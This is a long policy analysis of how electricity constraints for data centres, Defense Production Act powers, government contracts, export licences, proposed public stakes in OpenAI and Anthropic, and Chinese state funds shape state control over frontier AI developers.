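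The main obstacle to powering new data centres is time, not money. Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, estimate that a power plant for a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $5 billion, a small part of the site's total cost, and that a gigawatt serving customers can bring in $100 billion a year. The revenue figure is very optimistic and comes from a research firm that sells data on the power industry, but even a tenth of that revenue would cover the plant's cost in six months. According to 404 Media's *Data Centers Are Easy to Build*, a new data centre can be running within a year, while the infrastructure to power it could take a decade.

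### Getting a gigawatt site running

A developer that wants a gigawatt from the American grid needs land, and a city or county that will allow a data centre there. It then asks the local utility for a connection. Engineers model the grid at peak demand to see whether the new site would overload any equipment. If it would, the utility prices the upgrades and the developer decides whether to go ahead. A second study works out the physical connection and results in another bill.

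Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) blames much of the delay on the queue for these studies, which is first come, first served and almost free to join. Developers file speculative requests, or file the same project in several places, and have withdrawn 72% of all requests made since 2000. Each withdrawal can force engineers to redo the studies for projects further back in the queue. In October 2025, pending requests to connect data centres to the main Texas grid totalled 143.5 gigawatts, while the grid's record demand was 85.9 gigawatts.

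After the studies, the utility has to build the upgrades. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) describes utilities that promise 500 megawatts for 2027 and later move the date to 2029 because they can't get transformers or high-voltage breakers. The utilities often pay no penalty for the delay.

The region also needs enough power plants. PJM, which operates the grid in 13 states between Washington and Chicago, pays plants in advance to be available. For 2027–28 it secured 14.4% more capacity than expected peak demand. Its target was 20%, so it fell about 6.5 gigawatts short.

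| Step | Who controls it | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Land and zoning | City or county, or a federal agency on federal land | Varies by place |
| Interconnection study | Utility and grid operator, under federal and state rules | Median of 34 months from request to agreement, for power plants that signed in 2023 |
| Transmission upgrades | Utility, with state approval of major routes and federal or state approval of charges | Often several years |
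| New gas-fired generation | Plant owner, with state permits | At least four years for a plant on the grid |
| Air permit for on-site generation | State or local agency, under federal standards | Can take a year or more, even in the fastest states |
| Water supply and discharge | State and local authorities, under federal discharge rules | Varies by place and cooling system |

Power plants wait in a separate queue from data centres, so the 34 months is only a rough guide. Some steps can also run at the same time. But no single authority controls them all, and a refusal at almost any step can stop the project.

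### How much power AI will need

Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the capacity of the world's AI data centres at about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025. American AI data centres alone could need 100 gigawatts by 2030 if growth continues, according to Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026). All of American industry used an average of 120 gigawatts in 2025.

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues give a much higher forecast, in which annual additions of American data centres of every kind rise from 21 gigawatts in 2026 to 84 gigawatts in 2030. They expect the grid to gain only about 15 gigawatts of dependable capacity a year, rising to more than 20 by the end of the decade. Dependable capacity is what an operator can count on when supplies are tight, so a solar farm adds little if that happens after sunset. On this forecast, the country's spare capacity runs out by 2027.

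Forecasts like this have been badly wrong before. In 1999, the American coal industry claimed that information technology would need half the nation's electricity by 2020, according to Lovins (2025), who warns that companies could waste more than $100 billion on unneeded data centres and power supplies. More recently, PJM planned an emergency purchase of 6,800 megawatts of new supply. After utilities lowered their forecasts for data centres, it might need as little as 630 megawatts, Howland (2026) reports in *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*.

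Ostrovsky thinks American electricity supply will "probably" keep up, because companies that can afford the chips can also afford the power. The existing grid could also serve another 76 gigawatts of demand if data centres partly shut down when it is under most strain, cutting their annual consumption by 0.25%, the equivalent of switching off completely for 22 hours a year. CSIS's *Power Access for AI* adds that grid studies make connections slower and more expensive than necessary. When a data centre comes with its own generators and batteries, the studies count all of this equipment as extra demand at the worst moment, although the generators and batteries could offset the computers' consumption.

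Quick grid connections will be scarce for the next few years, but rules and queues cause much of the shortage. Officials can relieve that part without spending money.

### What Washington can do

Since 2025, the federal government has tried to speed up data centre projects, but it has limited power over the slowest steps. In July 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to hasten permits for data centres that add more than 100 megawatts of demand or cost at least $500 million, among other projects. He also told the Commerce Department to start offering these projects financial support, which could include loans, grants and tax incentives. But most data centres are on private land and need few federal permits, and an executive order can't override a county zoning board's decision.

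The government has more freedom on its own land. That same month, the Energy Department chose four of its sites for AI data centres: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. It invited private companies to build and finance the data centres. A developer there leases land from the federal government but still has to find electricity.

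The Energy Department can also order a power plant to keep running in an emergency, for up to 90 days at a time. In May 2025, it ordered a coal plant in Michigan to stay open past its scheduled closing date, and it later renewed the order. The department can use this authority to preserve existing supply, but not to build transmission lines.

The rules for connecting large customers to the grid matter more, and they are still unsettled. In October 2025, the Energy Secretary asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to take charge of these connections, which states had mostly handled. On 18 June 2026, FERC ordered the six regional grid operators it regulates to justify their rules within 60 days or propose new ones. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored "Show Cause" Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* explains that the orders didn't themselves change any rule.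 Sorg and Paullin (2026), in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*, report that the orders fell short of what the Trump administration wanted. The orders also don't cover the main Texas grid, which is largely outside FERC's authority.

FERC then rejected most of PJM's plan, which would have let data centres connect without bringing new power supply if they agreed to be cut off first in a shortage. FERC ruled on 9 October that the plan intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory, according to Howland (2026) in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*. On 16 November, PJM proposed studying new data centres and new power plants together in a single one-year review, which Howland (2026) describes in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. If FERC approves the proposal and PJM meets the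 deadline, the longest paperwork delay in the country's largest grid would shrink considerably.

### Household bills and local refusals

States and localities have their own reasons to resist. The cost of securing enough capacity in PJM rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in a year, and electricity suppliers pass such costs on to customers. Ostrovsky cites an independent market monitor's finding that data centres contributed up to a quarter, or 19 percentage points, of a 76% rise in the region's wholesale prices in the year to early 2026. However, between 2020 and 2025, retail prices often rose by less than the national average in states with many data centres, such as Virginia and Iowa, possibly because the fixed costs of the grid were spread over more sales.

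The dispute is largely about who pays for new lines and plants. PJM postponed its emergency power purchase in September after FERC objected to how PJM would divide the cost (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*). In July, consumer advocates from five states complained that FERC's orders left households exposed to the cost of grid upgrades (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*). If households do end up paying, the public will be subsidising AI through electricity bills, without a vote on public spending or any say over the developers.

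States have responded with special terms for large customers. Ohio's regulator decided in 2025 that new data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio must pay for at least 85% of the power they say they need, even if they use less. This protects other customers and discourages speculative requests. A Texas law from the same year requires large new customers to be able to cut their consumption when the grid is close to failing.

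Some places have stopped approving data centres. Developers and others have sued over these local moratoriums, arguing that they are unconstitutional. Heatmap covered the cases, and the newsletter Faster, Please! noted them.

### Generating power on site

Companies avoid relying on the grid mainly by building power plants beside their data centres. Holbrook and colleagues count 75 gigawatts of firm equipment orders for on-site plants and expect such plants to power about 3 gigawatts of American computing equipment by the end of 2026. OpenAI's 1.4-gigawatt campus in Shackelford County, Texas, uses more than 500 gas engines and no grid power. Anthropic's main Texas campus will have over 1.5 gigawatts of its own generation, and Meta designed a campus in Ohio never to connect to the PJM grid.

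It is uncertain how far off-grid data centres will spread. Most companies that promote them admit they want to join the grid eventually, according to Latitude Media's *A major fault line runs through the data center debate*. Grid power is usually cheaper and more reliable, and an off-grid site has no outside supply to help when thousands of chips change their power use at once.

A private power plant also needs permits, especially for air pollution. Federal rules require a long review if a simple gas-turbine plant could emit more than 250 tons a year of a pollutant such as nitrogen oxides while running flat out. At a fairly clean 0.10 grams per kilowatt-hour, a 250-megawatt plant stays just below the limit:

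250,000 kW × 8,760 hours × 0.10 g = 219 million g, or about 241 US tons

A gigawatt of generation would emit almost four times the limit. Developers can avoid the review by dividing a site into separate plants or accepting a legal cap on emissions, if regulators agree. The developer of Oracle's Project Jupiter, a campus for OpenAI in New Mexico, tried both. It applied for two plants and requested a cap of 248.9 tons a year for one that could have emitted 521. State officials judged that cap too close to the limit to enforce, and the developer lowered both plants' caps to 245 tons.

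The public then submitted about 7,155 comments, and the state agreed to hold a hearing. In April 2026 the developer withdrew both applications and redesigned the site around fuel cells, which produce electricity without burning gas and would emit about 37 tons. In August the state's supreme court paused the new application too, and in September it refused to lift the pause.

Texas, by contrast, gave a proposed 560-megawatt fuel-cell plant its air permit in less than four weeks, for a $900 fee. xAI got easier terms for Colossus 2, its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, by putting the power plant just across the state border in Mississippi. Mississippi let turbines run for up to a year without an air permit, then approved a permanent 1.2-gigawatt plant. Opponents are challenging the permit exemption in federal court.

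Developers with this much choice are hard for states to control. Each state can refuse a project, but a state that asks for too much may lose it to a neighbour. Gas supply narrows the choice somewhat, since a site also needs a pipeline. Project Jupiter's pipeline still had no approved route when it missed its August deadline, and it also needs federal approval.

### China and the Gulf

China has more electricity to offer. *China Built the Grid Under the AI War*, a Tech Trenches blog post, reports that China added 434 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity in 2025, while the United States added 53 gigawatts of large-scale generation and storage. The totals are not directly comparable, and wind and solar plants rarely run at full power. But if the Chinese additions averaged a sixth of their maximum output, they would supply 72 gigawatts, nearly three quarters of what American AI might need in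 2030. The technology analyst Rui Ma toured China's AI centres in 2025 and reported that people there regarded power as a "solved problem" (Fortune, 2025).

State-owned companies run China's grid, and since 2022 a national programme has steered new data centres towards western regions with plentiful energy. The government can therefore use electricity to influence AI development without waiting for a shortage. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several local governments were cutting the power bills of large data centres by up to half if they used Chinese chips. Cheap power helped the state build up its chip industry, and the supply of chips constrains Chinese developers more than electricity does.

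The United Arab Emirates uses energy to attract foreign developers. In May 2025, the UAE and the United States announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. G42, an Emirati company with close ties to the government, would build the first gigawatt, and OpenAI and Oracle agreed to operate it. The deal gives OpenAI a site with power and gives the UAE a role in frontier AI that it couldn't easily have won by training its own models.

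A developer that builds abroad still depends on governments. The Abu Dhabi campus needs the host country's support and American permission to export the chips. It is also exposed to war. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail the growth of AI computing, but could slow data-centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

### What governments ask for in return

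Developers' dependence on the state for electricity would lead towards a state-backed race if officials used their consent to influence which models developers train or who receives them. American authorities have mostly asked for other things. Texas regulators let two data centres take power directly from existing plants, on condition that within 30 minutes of an instruction the data centres cut their demand or switch to backup, and the plants send their full output to the grid. In December 2025, FERC ordered PJM to offer some data centres beside power plants an earlier connection if they accept interruptions, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*. Ohio wanted guaranteed payments, and New Mexico wanted enforceable limits on pollution.

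A power interruption could delay a training run by some hours, but it wouldn't let an official decide whether the run should happen. Neither would a payment guarantee or a pollution limit. The developer still pays for the model, directs its training and keeps it.

President Biden tried to attach conditions about AI itself. In a January 2025 order, he offered developers federal sites for gigawatt-scale data centres if they met security standards, bought some American-made chips and assessed what the models they developed there meant for national security. Trump revoked the order six months later, before anyone had built a data centre under it, and his own order on permits dropped those terms. Access to land and power can therefore carry conditions about models. But Washington may not insist on them, because a government that wants its companies to build faster than China's can't easily threaten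 to leave them without electricity. FERC justified its June orders partly by the need for "leading the global race on artificial intelligence". Rivalry between states is already a reason to help developers, but so far it has led Washington to attach fewer conditions to that help.

On this evidence, the need for electricity makes many parts of the American state gatekeepers, with different aims. On federal land, the state is closer to a partner. It would become a sponsor if the Commerce Department paid for data centres on a large scale, but developers with private money need permission and a grid connection much more than grants.

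A severe shortage could give officials more power over developers, because somebody would have to decide which data centres got electricity first. PJM's independent market monitor has asked FERC to establish that PJM may turn large customers away. FERC denied the complaint and left the issue to other cases, RTO Insider reports. Works in Progress favours auctioning places in a faster queue, which would keep the race commercial by letting the richest developers pay to connect sooner. Several grid operators have instead proposed ranking power plants for study by their readiness or value to the grid. If officials ranked data centres in a similar way and gave priority on national security grounds, they could decide which developer grew fastest without owning any of it.

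## What degrees of state involvement lie between customer and owner?

Rationing electricity is one way a government can influence AI developers without owning them. The possibilities can be ranked as eight roles, roughly from least control to most, and American officials have taken on or discussed most of them since 2025.

### Eight roles for the state

The table shows who pays, who decides and who receives the model in each role. It omits rivalry because a state can play any of these roles with or without a foreign rival in mind.

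| Role of the state | Who pays? | Who decides? | Who gets the model? | Legal power in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Investors and customers, including the state | The company | The company; the state uses it on the contract's terms | Ordinary procurement law |
| Host or subsidiser | Mostly investors and customers; the state adds land, grants or tax relief | The company, within any conditions attached | The company | Control of federal land; Congress for tax relief and most grants |
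| Guarantor | Private lenders, and the state if the borrower defaults | The company | The company | The Defense Production Act for defence needs, or a new law |
| Licensor | Investors and customers | The company decides what to train; the state decides who may use it | The company and approved users | Export-control law for foreign users; probably a new law for a general licence |
| Minority shareholder | Investors and customers; the state buys its shares or receives them free | The company | The company | Probably an act of Congress |
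| Holder of a veto share | Investors and customers | The company, unless the state blocks a decision | The company | The company's agreement, usually in return for an official approval |
| Director by legal compulsion | Investors and customers; the state pays for what it orders | The state, for the work it orders | The state receives what it ordered | The Defense Production Act for priority orders; probably a new law for more |
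| Owner and operator | The state | The state | The state | An act of Congress, and compensation for the owners |

A golden share lets its holder veto certain decisions, however few shares it owns. The US government got one in U.S. Steel in June 2025, as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. In an AI company, a golden share might let officials block a sale to foreign investors or the release of a model.

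The order of these degrees is only approximate. A government that can refuse a developer a licence has more power over it than one that owns a 5% stake without voting rights. State spending doesn't rise steadily with control either. The state pays nothing to license a developer and may pay nothing for shares, so it could gain a lot of control before spending much.

Full ownership is the most expensive role and the hardest to achieve legally. In 1952, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he couldn't do so without authority from Congress. The Constitution also requires the government to compensate owners for property it takes. Buying OpenAI at the $1.25 trillion valuation it sought from investors this autumn would cost more than a year of defence spending.

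### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president power to steer private industry for national defence. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that the president can require a company to accept federal contracts and put that work ahead of other orders. He must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government couldn't otherwise get it without seriously disrupting the civilian market.

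Computing power fits this description well. When chips are short, an agency could use a priority order to get served before a cloud company's other customers. It is much less clear that the Act lets officials make a developer train a model it doesn't want to sell, or remove restrictions from one it already sells. Pentagon officials reportedly threatened to use the Act against Anthropic in February 2026 but didn't do so, so no court had to decide the question.

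President Biden had used the Act more modestly in a 2023 order that required developers to report their largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The Act also allows loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies, but on a small scale by the standards of frontier AI. Purchases and subsidies above $50 million generally need an act of Congress. The Act's fund can carry over only $750 million of uncommitted money from one year to the next, about six days of the cash OpenAI expects to use in 2026. The Pentagon has requested $30.4 billion for the Act in the 2027 financial year, about two thirds of what OpenAI expects to use in 2026, but well over half of the request is for chemicals, minerals and munitions.

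The same public money could support more borrowing through a guarantee, because the government pays only if the borrower defaults. The Act lets agencies guarantee private loans to contractors and providers of critical infrastructure if they judge the work essential to national defence. It might therefore allow an administration to give OpenAI the kind of guarantee its finance chief described in 2025, though the administration would normally have to notify Congress of guarantees totalling more than $50 million.

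Most of these powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026. In late October, the Trump administration was still planning to use the Act's funding to increase fuel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*. A House bill that a committee approved 41–0 in April would extend the powers to 2031 and limit priority orders to declared emergencies and disasters. But the president can declare a national emergency himself, which weakens that limit.

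### Control that grows without ownership

Those who expect soft nationalisation, a view first set out in 2024, argue that Washington can get nearly everything it wants from AI developers without buying them. They listed thirteen sets of tools, each ranging from mild to severe. For example, officials could ask for reports on large training runs, then require approval for each run, then license developers, and finally ban some training. For staff, the tools range from security clearances to travel restrictions and government employment.

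On this view, officials combine the tools as needed and take full ownership only as a last resort. Most American policymakers believe private competition keeps the country ahead, so they would be reluctant to end it. Google and Meta have also built their AI laboratories into the rest of their businesses, which would make the laboratories hard to buy separately.

In one of the proponents' scenarios, American intelligence learns in 2029 that China is developing swarms of autonomous drones. The US government responds by requiring AI developers to devote substantial resources to military AI, putting government representatives on their boards and rationing advanced chips through permits. The developers remain private, but the government funds and directs part of their work and treats China as the rival. This comes close to a state-backed race without nationalisation in the ordinary sense.

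Critics objected at the time that the term "soft nationalisation" covers too much. Government contracts and inspections are normal in many American industries that nobody would call nationalised. If every new contract counts as soft nationalisation, almost anything the federal government does will seem to confirm it. A fairer test is whether officials gain a say over what developers train or release.

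By that test, events since 2024 have fit the idea fairly well. The government gained influence over releases in 2026 through existing powers and informal talks. But its control hasn't grown steadily. Officials withdrew one important restriction within weeks, and a court ruled against another.

### Contracts, the Genesis Mission and a blacklisting

The government's role as a customer grew first. In mid-2025, the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to speed up the armed forces' use of advanced AI. A year later, the White House directed national security agencies to deploy commercial models faster, Asianet Newsable reports. The Pentagon contracts matter more for access than for money, since the maximum value of one would have covered about four days of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026.

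In November 2025, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme to speed up scientific research with AI. It connects the national laboratories' computers and data so researchers can train scientific models and run AI agents. Trump compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project, and two dozen organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to collaborate. The government is a customer and host for these companies. It also owns and operates some of the computers and scientific models, but the companies still decide what frontier models to build.

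The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed how a customer can put pressure on a supplier. Anthropic had ruled out certain uses of Claude, the government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. That label keeps a company's products out of defence work and is usually used to protect military systems from sabotage by foreign adversaries.

Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the government had acted under two laws. In August 2026, a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law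 firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

The majority's reasoning could apply to other developers, since most can change or restrict a model after a customer starts using it. A government worried about this might insist on its own copy, which would bring it closer to acquiring the finished model. But neither the contracts nor the designation gave the Pentagon a role in training.

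Anthropic could afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer because it had other buyers and plenty of private money. A developer struggling to pay for compute would have found it harder to refuse the Pentagon. Rising costs could therefore make each public contract harder to turn down, which would increase the government's control even if it spent no more on AI.

### The June licences and the talks about releases

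The Commerce Department acted as a licensor in June 2026, when it required a licence for foreign users, which led Anthropic to switch off Mythos and Fable for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the requirement also covered foreign nationals living in the United States, and that businesses and government users in allied countries had no remedy under their contracts.

The department said it was concerned that the models lacked proper safeguards. It first authorised release to some trusted partners, and by the end of June it had lifted the controls, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). The department had used export law to control foreigners' access, but Americans lost access too. A general power to license AI models would need a clearer legal basis, but a developer with millions of users may not notice much difference between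 such a power and an order like this while the order is in force.

Officials also influenced releases less formally. PYMNTS describes the government's review of new models as voluntary, but in early July the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could widely release its most powerful models, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). Smillie reports in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.* (2026) that Sam Altman said OpenAI made "many changes" during its talks with the administration before going ahead with a release, but didn't say what they were.

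A developer that had just watched Anthropic switch off two models had good reason to cooperate with a voluntary review. The government therefore gained some say over releases without paying for development, buying shares or receiving a model of its own, but it still didn't decide when OpenAI or Anthropic would start training a model.

### Three proposals for public shares

On 5 June 2026, President Trump told reporters that AI companies could give "pieces" of themselves to the American public, making the public their partner. Deutscher (2026) reports in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* that White House officials had been discussing the idea with Altman for more than a year. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a much larger public share that week, and Trump said that on economics the two "aren't that far apart".

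| | Trump | OpenAI | Sanders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the stake | Unspecified | 5%, with similar stakes from other developers | 50% of AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales |
| How the public gets it | The companies give shares | The company gives shares | A one-time tax that companies pay in shares |
| Who votes the shares | Unspecified | Unspecified | An independent commission |
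| New capital for the company | None mentioned | None | None |
| Stated reason | People who benefit from AI will like it better | To share the gains from AI | Democratic control of AI and shared gains |

*'It would make 'em rich'* (Hale, 2026) quotes the remarks that contain Trump's reason. Vice President JD Vance said the president preferred shares to cash payments, according to Tom's Hardware.

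The Financial Times reported on 2 July that OpenAI had offered the US government a 5% stake in the company. The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026) bases its figure on the company's $852 billion valuation by investors in March. The government would pay no cash and would hold the shares through a public wealth fund. OpenAI had proposed such a fund in an April policy paper and said its returns could be paid to households.

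The payments would be small at first. Selling the whole stake at that valuation would fund a one-time payment of about $125 to each American. In *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, Mallaby, who co-hosts a podcast at the Council on Foreign Relations, calculated that a broader version, a 5% stake in America's 12 largest AI-related companies, would give each citizen under 18 a little less than $20,000. He thought this wouldn't make up for a serious loss of career prospects.

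The Sanders bill would do more to change who controls the companies. According to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, a seven-member commission would use the public's votes to block decisions that hurt Americans. The president would nominate the members from a bipartisan list provided by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Companies with both AI and other businesses would have to separate them. A 5% annual dividend from the fund would pay each American just over $1,000.

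OpenAI's offer would make the government a minority shareholder, while the Sanders bill would give the public something close to joint ownership. The bill's commission could stop a training run if it won enough votes, so the bill is the only one of the three proposals that clearly affects who makes decisions. Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress.

Anthropic hadn't discussed a government stake with the White House by early July, according to a Reuters source cited by PYMNTS. But it had supported a related idea, which Axios describes as investment accounts for everyone, with priority for people whose jobs AI might disrupt. This would spread ownership of capital without making the government a shareholder in Anthropic. Google and Meta hadn't said they would take part in OpenAI's plan either.

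### What has happened since July

No developer appears to have handed over any shares as of early December 2026, and the law is one obstacle. Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, reported that no legal mechanism existed for the plan. Axios expected a deal with the developers to need an act of Congress, whereas officials acquired the government's 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel under an existing law on chip subsidies. Even the Intel deal faces a lawsuit disputing the government's right to own part of a listed company without authority from Congress.

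The House bill on the Defense Production Act would bar the government from holding 15% or more of a company through investments made under that law, and would require it to sell its shares as soon as commercially feasible, according to Legis1. A 5% stake would fit under that cap, but a permanent public fund would conflict with the duty to sell. The bill had no Senate counterpart in mid-August, and Patterson expected Congress to do little more that year once members left to campaign for the midterms.

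The companies' circumstances have also changed. Anthropic went public in November, so a gift of its shares would now face objections from public shareholders, who might sue. OpenAI is still private and has put off its listing until 2027. At the $1.25 trillion valuation it sought in the autumn, a 5% stake would be worth $62.5 billion, so the gift would cost its investors more than it would have in July.

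### A search for consent or for money

If a shortage of private capital were bringing the state in, we would expect public money to flow to the developers. Under the proposals, wealth would move the other way, because investors would give up part of their companies and get no cash in return. That makes sense if the companies want political consent and the politicians want the public to share the gains.

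The US government has taken other recent stakes in response to scarce capital. In May 2026, the Commerce Department agreed to give nine quantum-computing companies about $2 billion in return for shares. Jonathan Hillman, who tracks these deals for the Council on Foreign Relations, had counted 30 announced since January 2025, worth $26.7 billion in total. He told Patterson and Mallaby that most went to strategically important fields that lacked private money. He has described a stake in OpenAI as closer to political insurance than industrial policy.

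Kalash explains that, for a company with an enormous valuation, giving away a small share as insurance could be cheaper than facing harsh regulation, an antitrust case or a forced break-up. Tom's Hardware reports that the 5% offer emerged days after Washington delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the proposal looked like a political move to win favour with the administration.

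Mallaby thinks money is a factor. In his view, OpenAI is in a weak financial position and wants to show investors that the government is on its side. Investors might then expect the company to receive public contracts, which would make its shares easier to sell. He points to the case of Intel, in which the Commerce Secretary reportedly called other technology leaders and asked them to consider the company's chips.

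The arithmetic makes his argument plausible. After giving away 5% of the company, existing shareholders would own 95% of what they owned before:

break-even rise in value = (1 ÷ 0.95) − 1 ≈ 5.3%

If government backing raised OpenAI's value by more than 5.3%, its shareholders would be better off. Faster approval of new models or a successful listing could be worth that much. OpenAI's later difficulty in raising money also fits Mallaby's account, as does the lack of interest from Anthropic, which needed help far less.

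Two facts count against this explanation. Altman first raised the idea of giving the government a stake in 2025, well before this autumn's disappointing funding round. OpenAI also wanted its competitors to give similar stakes, and if they all did, the gift would not make OpenAI the government's favourite. Selling 5% at the March valuation would have raised $42.6 billion, nearly as much cash as the company expects to use up in 2026. If OpenAI mainly wanted cash and could find buyers, selling the shares would make more sense than giving them away.

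The terms of any deal would help settle the question. Guaranteed public purchases for OpenAI alone would support Mallaby's argument, but if every developer gave passive stakes to a shared fund, the deal would look more like an attempt to win consent. For now, the proposals are weak evidence that frontier AI needs more money than private investors can provide. At most, they suggest that the high cost of AI made one developer more eager for official approval.

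### Shareholder, customer and regulator at once

A government with shares in a developer would profit from the products it is supposed to regulate. Axios gives the example of an official deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. Delaying the model might protect the public but lower the value of the public's shares. Smaller competitors would also object if the stake looked like a government endorsement.

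A state that buys from a company it has invested in faces another conflict of interest, because an agency could favour that company's model over a better or cheaper one. Mallaby also worries about corruption, since an administration could choose deals that helped the president's friends or family. Kalash fears a state might use its shares to influence what a model may say, or to turn AI into a surveillance tool.

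He would put the shares in a separate public fund not controlled by any ministry that buys or regulates AI. The fund would have limited or no voting rights, and any board members would be independent and look after only its financial interests. Public contracts would remain open to competing bids, and the company would get no exemption from antitrust, liability or safety rules.

Kalash also wants a clear rule against automatic rescues, so that a small stake doesn't become a way to pass private losses to taxpayers. If the state provides money or computing power, it should get something in return, such as a share of revenue or an option to buy shares. For essential public services, he suggests requiring continued access to the model and storing key safety documents with a third party. These measures would make the rule against rescues easier to keep, because officials could let a company fail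 without losing the systems they depend on.

Sanders and Kalash disagree most about whether to use the voting rights that come with the public's shares. Kalash wants the shares to be passive, to keep politicians from controlling the models. Sanders wants the shares voted, because he thinks a handful of technology executives already have too much control. A passive fund avoids political control but does little to limit the executives' control, so anyone worried about both would have to rely on laws that apply to every developer.

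Some conflicts would remain even with a well-protected fund. Patterson points out that selling a large stake could push down the share price. The government might therefore find it hard to sell. One version of OpenAI's plan would put the shares into children's investment accounts. Millions of families would then lose money when a regulator delayed a model, and they could pressure politicians however independent the fund was.

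A government can also misuse its position without owning shares. The Pentagon owned no part of Anthropic when it went from disagreeing over contract terms to imposing a security designation, which the California court found to be unconstitutional retaliation. Kalash's safeguards would keep a state shareholder away from procurement and regulation, but they wouldn't stop an angry government customer from using the state's security powers.

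## How much do other governments pay for frontier AI?

Governments often announce AI funds long before they spend the money. An announced total may include private investment that officials only hope to attract, and a fund's owners can take several years to pay in even its registered capital. Announced totals therefore make public spending on AI outside the United States look larger than it is.

### Chinese state funds

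The largest Chinese total is for government guidance funds, which steer public money into favoured industries, often through private fund managers. By the end of 2024 they had commitments of 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion), according to Wang's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. But that figure counts registered capital, not money paid in, and it built up over two decades across every industry. Nearly a quarter of the funds' capital went to AI-related firms between 2000 and 2023. If a quarter of all the commitments eventually went to such firms, the total would be about $270 billion, roughly a third of what the American hyperscalers are investing in 2026 alone.

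The central government also runs more specialised funds. Its semiconductor fund, known as the Big Fund, has backed chipmakers such as SMIC since 2014, and its third phase has 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion). In January 2025 the government set up a 60 billion yuan fund for young AI companies. Zhang (2025) reports that all 60 billion came from the Big Fund's third phase, so the 344 billion already includes it.

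In March 2025, Chinese officials said a new state venture fund would raise $138 billion over 20 years from local governments and private firms, according to GZERO Media's *China announces a state-backed AI fund*. The government later launched the fund with 100 billion yuan ($14 billion), about a tenth of that amount, to invest in AI and other priority industries.

Local funds rely on private money too. Guangzhou's AI fund has a target of 20 billion yuan, but the city and its districts will supply at most 40% of it, according to Yicai Global's *Guangzhou Forms USD2.9 billion Fund to Help Chinese City Become Global Vertical*. Some cities also give companies vouchers that cover part of their computing bills. Shanghai set aside 600 million yuan (about $84 million) for these in 2025, enough to pay for two days of OpenAI's compute that year. China Mobile, a state-owned telecom company, planned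 to spend about 37 billion yuan ($5 billion) on computing infrastructure in 2025, but it earns most of its money from customers.

In a broader estimate from June 2025, Bank of America analysts forecast that the Chinese government would supply up to 400 billion yuan ($56 billion) of the country's AI investment that year.

The conditions attached to this money are mostly commercial or local. According to Wang, national funds pass capital to regional funds, which pass it to private investors. Local officials, who change posts every three to five years, often require a company to reinvest in their area. More than 80% of Chinese venture deals let investors demand their money back with interest if the company misses a target, such as a deadline for going public. These terms can influence where a developer builds and how soon it goes public, but they don't let officials decide which model it trains.

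### Who pays for the Chinese developers

DeepSeek took no outside investment until June 2026, when it raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), according to *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise* (Li, 2026). State investors supplied only 2% of that. In October it raised another 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion), 27% of it from state investors, according to *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (智东西, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report by The Information. The new state investors included China Mobile, China Telecom and China Life. Over both rounds, state investors supplied about 19% of the money and technology companies about 42%.

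The state owns less of DeepSeek than its share of the funding suggests. Company records in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* show that the October investors together hold 17.3% of the company. If the state supplied 27% of that round, its stake from the round is a little under 5%, about the share OpenAI offered Washington. In the June round, every investor except the national AI fund had to give up its voting rights.

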